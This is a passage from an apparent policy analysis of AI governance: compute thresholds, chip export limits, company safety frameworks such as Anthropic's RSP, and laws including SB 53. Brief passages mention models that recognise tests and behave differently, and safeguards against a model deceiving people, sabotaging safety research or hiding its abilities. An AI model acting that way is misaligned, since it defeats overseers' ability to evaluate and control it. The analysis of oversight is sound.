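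By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although developers were expected to release tens of models above it in the coming months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called this an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. Parliament and Council amended the Act that summer, but the consolidated text of 27 July, reproduced in *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, keeps the threshold at 10^25. The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August.

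There are reasons to delay changing the threshold. A company planning a training run months ahead needs to know which rules will apply to it, and leaving the threshold unchanged keeps it between the two corrections implied by the arithmetic. Raising it to 10^26 would also have left only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above it, out of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical compute estimate. Mistral's two entries, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, would have fallen below it, which may help to explain France's interest in raising it.

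Nearly all the pressure has been to raise the threshold, because the companies above it can lobby and the people an unexamined model might harm have no comparable voice. The Commission's own priorities fit this pattern. Designation is the Act's main protection against leaving out models that should be covered, and the Commission put off the criteria for it, among other things. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model is also new, and held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

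So the failure is partly open and partly quiet. People have argued publicly about over-inclusion for two years, though no revision has followed. A capable model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP attracts no such attention, because the Act does not require its developer to tell the Commission about it.

### Export limits on computers and chips

US export law has used numerical limits on computing power for decades, and officials have had to revise them repeatedly. In the 1990s, officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell machines above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. By 2002, a series of increases had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 figure.

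Ordinary progress in computing forced most of these changes to the export limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop with tanks around it because the computer was fast enough to be restricted. Manufacturers that were losing sales had a strong reason to demand a higher limit, and Congress could slow the increases by insisting on time to review them.

Raising the threshold did not fix the measure. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 2000 that the controls were ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled machines into one powerful system. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with another metric in 2006.

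The limits on AI chips went through a similar cycle much faster. Ansari describes the October 2022 and October 2023 rules, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China based on their performance. The first version covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the speed of its A100 chip, cut the connection to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. A year later, the US government dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply. In 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too, then reversed that decision within months.

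This record shows that officials can revise a technical threshold often, and even tighten it, if they can see how companies avoid it. Nvidia sold the A800 openly and published its specifications. Training compute is much harder to see, and a developer that redesigned its training to stay just below 10^25 FLOP would have no reason to announce it.

### Other ways to draw the line

A *relative threshold* moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (90% interval: 6 to 35), while the number above a fixed threshold would grow faster each year. The steadier count largely solves the regulator's staffing problem.

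But a relative threshold gives each leading company some control over its rivals' duties. Just before Grok-3 appeared, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra's, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. If the rule applied to models already on sale, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would all have fallen out of it that day, although they were no safer than before. Erben and colleagues add that companies might time their disclosures to move the threshold, and that a relative threshold still misses models that become capable through better algorithms. For such reasons they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

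Capability tests measure the right thing, and Article 51 already allows classification based on them, but it is hard to get results that different people can check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels at which leading developers say a model becomes dangerous. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it would cause, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. Companies often rely on private tests, so it is hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed any of these thresholds.

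Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' wording into common minimum levels. For cyberattacks, they estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Many of the inputs are their own provisional judgements. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to set a number. A law that triggered duties at a given level of biological risk, or capped capability at that level, would face the same lack of evidence.

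Tests also come late, since a developer can fully test a model only after training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests are unsuitable as the primary threshold because no set of evaluations can account for every risk. If test results determine which models need testing, someone also has to test every model. A cheap screening test might make this practical, but models that recognise tests and behave differently during them could pass it.

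Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), they suggest a trigger for regulation such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk depends on a developer's overall conduct, including how it secures its models and uses them internally.

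This approach deals well with several changes that weaken compute thresholds. It covers a company that spends billions on AI whether the company improves its models through pre-training, reinforcement learning or longer inference. Nobody has to decide whether R1 is a new model or a version of V3, and the rule applies from the start to models the company never releases. Spending figures also appear in accounts that auditors already check.

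A spending threshold can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A start-up could distil a capable system from a larger one, or build a specialised biological model, for far less than the threshold. A fixed sum also becomes outdated as budgets grow, though mainly by covering more companies. A company could also try to stay below the threshold by moving its research into a separate firm, so the law would need rules on affiliates like those that competition and tax authorities use.

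SB 53 already combines the two kinds of trigger, but its heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both. A company with huge revenues and a very efficient model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP escapes them, as does a small company with a model above that threshold. If meeting either trigger were enough, the duties would apply to both companies, but also to many firms that pose little danger. A large company with no advanced models could have the same duties as OpenAI, unless the law measured its spending on AI development instead of its total revenue.

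## Voluntary principles and company commitments

Broad AI principles have so far survived the arrival of each new kind of model because they refer to no specific technology and contain few requirements that anyone can check. Companies have made more specific promises, such as testing their models at fixed intervals. Outsiders can check some of these promises, and companies tend to revise them once keeping them becomes burdensome.

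### Principles that fit every model

In May 2024 the OECD added a sentence to its Recommendation on AI, stating that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. Few companies were using AI agents at the time, but the sentence applies very well to agents.

Suppose a bank runs an agent that moves money between accounts, and gives a night-shift employee a stop button. The agent makes a bad transfer in two seconds, and the employee notices ten minutes later. The principle asks for such mechanisms only "as appropriate", so the bank can say it complied, and nobody has the job of judging whether it did. The principle still applies to the agent, but there is no way to tell whether it reduces the harm.

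### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, to mark AI-generated images and audio, and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. (Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.) Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

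*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all sixteen companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

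The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

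The study is much better evidence about disclosure than about safety. A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Fourteen companies also got full scores for marking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

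The commitments also applied only to models above a certain level of capability, and that level was redefined within two months. The July version covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. Under the September wording, the commitments would not have covered a cheaper model with nearly the same abilities as the company's best one.

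Nobody withdrew the commitments when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. The companies had said they would follow them until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House never set up a way to monitor whether they did. The commitments have probably failed quietly in the weakest areas, though the missing evidence makes it hard to be sure.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

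At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more precise promise, and four others joined later. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a *frontier safety framework*, a document that lists the capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply when they appear. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

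The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. By early 2026, twelve companies had such a framework, compared with twenty signatories, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The commitments set no penalty for signatories without one.

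The only enforcement came from outside the companies. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before publishing any safety information on it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The politicians could make the accusation only because the pledge was specific enough to check against a release date.

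### How Anthropic's policy worked

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain capability. The models of 2023 needed ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3, which included stronger protection against theft and misuse.

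Anthropic's policy required the company to stop if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate protection, and most readers took this as a promise to pause.

The policy changed what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block those about dangerous weapons. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. This is the company's own account of the policy's effect, but users could see the classifiers at work, and some other developers built similar ones.

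Anthropic had already loosened smaller commitments. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the policy's first version. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to provide the required safety buffer, which was meant to catch a dangerous capability well before a model reached it. Anthropic resolved both problems by changing the requirements. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. The reasons were sensible, since rushed tests were worse tests and nobody knew how to predict such a buffer with confidence.

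In May 2025, eight days before its ASL-3 safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, while the earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk ASL-3 was meant to address.

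The promise to pause also had an escape clause, whose wording Williams and Freund trace in an analysis published through the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In version 1.0, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

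Widening the escape clause turned an exception for emergencies into one for ordinary competition. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eleven notable changes under version 2.0, but not this one.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table compares the new version with its predecessors.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
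|---|---|---|
| Risks it cannot make acceptable | Implied pause, with an escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | Future ASL-4 security, never clearly defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and a list of safety projects to pursue |
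| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Removed |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | Removed |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models, and a roadmap of safety goals |

An appendix still contains a limited duty to delay. For example, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition may seldom be met.

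Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was that its competitors had made no equivalent one. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the company withdrew the promise before the conflict it feared had happened.

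It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Inconclusive tests made this worse. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

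Critics answer that the promise was useful because it would have been embarrassing to break. Breaking a public pledge by deploying a dangerous model would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a Risk Report in which the company admits a high risk and explains why it is going ahead will probably attract much less attention. Some people also felt misled, since Anthropic had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was under the terms of its footnote. Others worried that companies which had copied the first policy would now copy the retreat.

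Williams and Freund share several of these concerns, and add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Their first reaction was negative but softened as they studied the text. They had never thought a pause likely, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also think the Risk Reports are a real gain, because no other developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead, or covered models it used only in-house.

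Their argument holds only if Anthropic was likely to break its old promise. If there was a fair chance that it would have paused, dropping the promise for the sake of honesty made a pause less likely. Nobody outside the company can know how large that chance was, and the company may not have known either.

### The threshold for automated research

One trigger in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic added it in version 2.0 and has redefined it repeatedly:

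- In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower one was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher one was a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.
- On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold.
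- Version 3.0 defined the remaining one as a model able to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, version 3.1 made clear that this meant doubling the progress of AI as a whole, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity.
- In July, version 3.4 added a second route, a set of models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also settled that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

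Because progress compounds, doubling its rate has a large effect. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms together normally increase a model's effective scale ninefold in a year. At double the rate, the increase would be 81-fold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's evidence in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from figures in the private version of the report, just short of the doubling required. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.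 Readers can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner quotes an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that bases the decision on what the company expects from future models. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Potential shareholders were more likely to learn of the decision than members of the public who relied on those pages.

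The declaration gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. Once crossing the line no longer implied a pause, the company declared it crossed on the basis of expectation rather than proof. But crossing the line now requires much less of Anthropic. The company must do security research, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and have its Risk Reports reviewed externally. Security strong enough to resist a hostile state remains a recommendation. It is also unclear whether the limited duty to delay can apply yet. That duty depends on a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic said the day before the amendment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

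Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had nevertheless postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own initiative, not a response to any incident.

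He also announced a trial waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the law he proposes would set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much delay the company thinks it can accept when acting alone.

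The delay is evidence that a company can stop despite competitive pressure. Investors did not punish it, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The delay is much weaker evidence that the policy works as a binding rule, because Amodei chose the length and the conditions and could have chosen no delay at all. Critics were also dissatisfied, and earlier that month a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

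### Announced changes and unannounced ones

Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP was mostly an open failure. The company announced it, gave its reasons and published the old text beside the new, so critics could argue about it within days. But parts of the policy's history were much less visible. The wider escape clause went largely unnoticed for more than a year, while many people still believed the promise was unconditional. Version 3.0 also dropped the policy's earlier references to cyberattacks without explanation, in the year when developers produced models unusually good at carrying them out.

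In the Seoul commitments, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. That text has not changed, but Anthropic's policy no longer promises to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the commitment. A company that sets its own thresholds can always argue that it has not crossed them, and the commitments do not name anyone to decide whether it has.

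In April 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirmed the change in risk and said publicly what it was doing. OpenAI announced this clause, along with its decision to stop tracking persuasion as a risk category and handle it through its other policies.

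OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of most models, but its list of changes did not mention this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed the change by comparing the old and new documents. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safety training, so the change was substantive.

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the pledge almost seven years later, in February 2025. A company blog post introduced the new principles and mentioned global competition for AI leadership, but reporters had to compare the old and new lists to show what had been removed. The pledge was still clear and no new type of model had made it obsolete, but Google no longer wanted to be bound by it.

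In all of these cases, outsiders could find the change because the earlier text was public. If a company keeps its wording but stops doing the work, outsiders can't detect that by comparing texts. The 17% average for weight security may include some companies that have done this, and others that protect their weights well but don't talk about it.

### The case for voluntary regimes

The best argument for voluntary rules is that companies can revise them quickly. Anthropic published version 3.1 of its policy 37 days after version 3.0, because readers had pointed out that the research threshold could mean two different things. By July it had issued five versions in one year. The EU, by contrast, still uses the compute threshold that negotiators chose in 2023.

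Voluntary frameworks have also addressed problems that the law handles badly. The AI Act's application to models that never leave the developer is still disputed, while Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which makes later revisions easier to notice. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met a goal in its new roadmap for testing its own safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early, though the company judged this itself.

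Companies also copy each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of the first RSP, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later made parts of such frameworks compulsory. By then, developers had tried capability thresholds and safety reports, so legislators had working examples to borrow.

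Copying can also spread weaker rules. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause that lets it relax its commitments in response to competitors, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, since both companies faced the same pressure. But once a company has relaxed a strict policy, its rivals can hardly cite that policy as a reason to keep their own.

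The speed that makes these regimes adaptable also makes them easy to weaken. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. They can tighten or loosen a threshold in a few weeks, and the people it protects have no vote.

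## Technical and procedural mandates

A company can rewrite its own safety policy in a few weeks, but it can't rewrite a legal duty to test, document, label or report. How long such a duty stays useful depends largely on what it prescribes. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), distinguish three kinds of rule, which milk can illustrate:

- A *technology-based* rule prescribes a design or method. A dairy must heat its milk to 72°C for fifteen seconds.
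- A *performance-based* rule prescribes a result. The milk may contain no more than a set number of bacteria, however the dairy achieves this.
- A *management-based* rule requires a process. The dairy must work out where contamination could get in, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and keep records.

Most regulation has traditionally been of the first kind, according to The Regulatory Review's *Types of Regulation* (2016). This kind seems likely to age worst. If someone invents a way to kill bacteria without heat, dairies will complain about the heating rule, and its failure will be obvious. But if a heat-resistant bacterium appears, every dairy could keep heating its milk correctly while customers fell ill.

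A rule that prescribes a result should last longer than one that prescribes a method, because companies can change their methods without a change in the law. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, says the US aviation regulator's performance standards have this advantage. But someone has to measure the result, and companies can cheat on the test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) advises officials to look closely at enforcement before they choose this kind of rule.

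A required process should keep covering new hazards longest, because the company has to look for ones the regulator never thought of. Coglianese and Lazer studied food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and found that management-based rules can work well where firms differ from one another and their results are hard to monitor. The monitoring condition fits advanced AI very well. Whether the firms differ enough is more doubtful, since only a few companies build the most advanced models, though each new model may differ a lot from the last. The main weakness of these rules is that people disagree about what counts as "good management", so a company can comply with a poor plan.

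### The EU's high-risk requirements

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, mix all three kinds. Some prescribe a design, such as automatic event logging and a way for the people overseeing the system to stop it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Others prescribe a result, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy". Others prescribe a process, such as risk management that the provider must carry out for as long as the system is in use.

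The two-person check is probably the most vulnerable to better technology, because it works only while people can spot the system's mistakes. Once the software matches faces better than its reviewers do, they will have little basis for disagreeing with it, and requiring two of them to sign off may add almost nothing.

Nobody can test such predictions yet, because the high-risk requirements have never applied. The reason lies mostly in how the Act fills in its general terms. It does not define an "appropriate" level of accuracy for a CV-sorting tool. Instead it uses the EU's usual method for products such as toys and machinery:

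1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards.
2. Their committees, made up largely of industry and national experts, draft the standards and agree on them.
3. The Commission checks each standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows a listed standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. A company may use another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.

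This arrangement should in principle adapt well to new capabilities, because "appropriate accuracy" applies to an agent as easily as to a scoring program, and a committee can update a standard without a vote in Parliament. But the law can adapt only as quickly as the committees write the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and they still weren't available when companies needed them.

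### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments that Parliament and Council passed in 2026, postponed the deadlines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for listed uses such as hiring and education moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect only days before the original 2 August 2026 deadline.

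The delay has a practical defence. Without standards, the maker of a CV-sorting tool would have had to guess what level of accuracy a court might later find appropriate. A large company could pay lawyers to defend its guess, while a small one might have left the market. Authorities in the 27 countries could also have reached different views. Keeping the deadline without enforcing it would have been worse, because the people the duty was meant to protect would have thought it was being enforced.

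The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it confirmed the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for. The duties will now begin on those dates even if the standards are not ready, unless legislators postpone them again.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. She considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems too demanding, and the delay leaves most of them in place. Someone who thinks the requirements are reasonable could reach much the same conclusion, since job applicants go without the protection for another sixteen months and the Act depends on outside committees as much as before.

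The criticism is mostly right about the design, though the Omnibus changed parts of it. It narrowed the term "safety component", so that AI used only for convenience or performance no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger people. It also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. That should save companies from following two sets of standards, but it gives more work to standards bodies that were late with a narrower request.

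The delay will also have a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A CV-sorting tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without ever meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Few companies leave software unchanged for years, but the provider makes the first judgement about whether an update is substantial, so the exemption could easily become a quiet failure.

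### Marking AI-generated content

The Omnibus also gave providers of generators already on the market four extra months to comply with Article 50(2), which requires them to mark synthetic content, so there is hardly any record of the requirement's effect.

The duty requires both a method (machine-readable marking) and a result (software can detect the content as artificial). The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The article does not name a technique, though a recital suggests several, including watermarks and *metadata*, the hidden information stored with a file. The duty should therefore outlast any particular watermark and become more demanding as marking improves.

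A label on AI-generated content can be lost after the content leaves the provider. Suppose an image generator writes "made with AI" into the metadata of every picture, and a user posts a screenshot of one. The screenshot is a new file without the label, even though the provider did what it had promised. A watermark embedded in the pixels would be more likely to survive, so a provider might use both.

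Text is harder to watermark. One common method secretly splits the model's vocabulary in half each time the model chooses a word, and nudges it towards one half. About 50% of the words in ordinary text come from the favoured half, while in marked text it might be 75%. In a 200-word passage, a detector would find about 150 favoured words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. In a 12-word message it would find nine instead of six, and unmarked text scores at least that high about 7% of the time. If someone asks another model to reword the long passage completely, the count drops to around 100.

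People who want to deceive can download an open-weight generator and remove the code that adds the mark. The marking duty in Article 50(2) is therefore likely to work best on content from people who were not trying to deceive anyone. It is still useful, because much misleading content starts as an ordinary picture that somebody reposts without its context. But a provider can prove that every file left its servers with a mark, and the article does not require it to check how many marks survive. That makes Article 50(2) a good candidate for quiet failure. Detecting that failure would require sampling what people see online.

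### Frameworks that companies write themselves

For the most advanced models, lawmakers have mostly chosen the third kind of rule. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on large developers whose models exceed its compute trigger. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to do the following:

1. Publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it will apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.
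2. Implement the framework and comply with it.
3. Publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of the risk assessments made under the framework and their results.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.
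5. Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
6. Review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

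SB 53 lets California enforce the commitments a developer makes in its own framework, but it does not set the thresholds or safeguards, or specify when a developer must stop. It also protects employees who work on AI risks if they report a violation, which matters because outsiders see little of the work.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was close to a required result. The governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the ban and copies most of California's duties.

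New York's law is stricter than SB 53 in some places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which the developers fund, must agree to the schedule for reports on internal use. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU has a similar arrangement in the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. As with the code on marking content, signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

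A signatory writes a framework and defines *risk tiers*, levels of risk based on measurable capabilities. It then assesses each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatory reports the results to the Commission's AI Office and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must act, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The two state laws require such action only if the developer's own framework does.

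| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, for four named risks |
| Duty to hold back a model | Only if the framework contains one | Only if the framework contains one | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria |
| First report of a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
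| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's would be about $1 million per violation, so its law probably relies more on public embarrassment than on fines.

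### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

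The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that this rating triggered another commitment in OpenAI's framework, which called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Since it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, it concluded that the safeguards did not apply.

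Critics disputed OpenAI's reading of the documents. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI's evidence was also open to question, because the company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if OpenAI's reading was right, the decision depended on a measurement that only OpenAI could make and that it admitted was imperfect.

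OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as policy, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. The timing is much harder to defend, because OpenAI could have clarified the framework before it had a finished product but published the clarification alongside the release.

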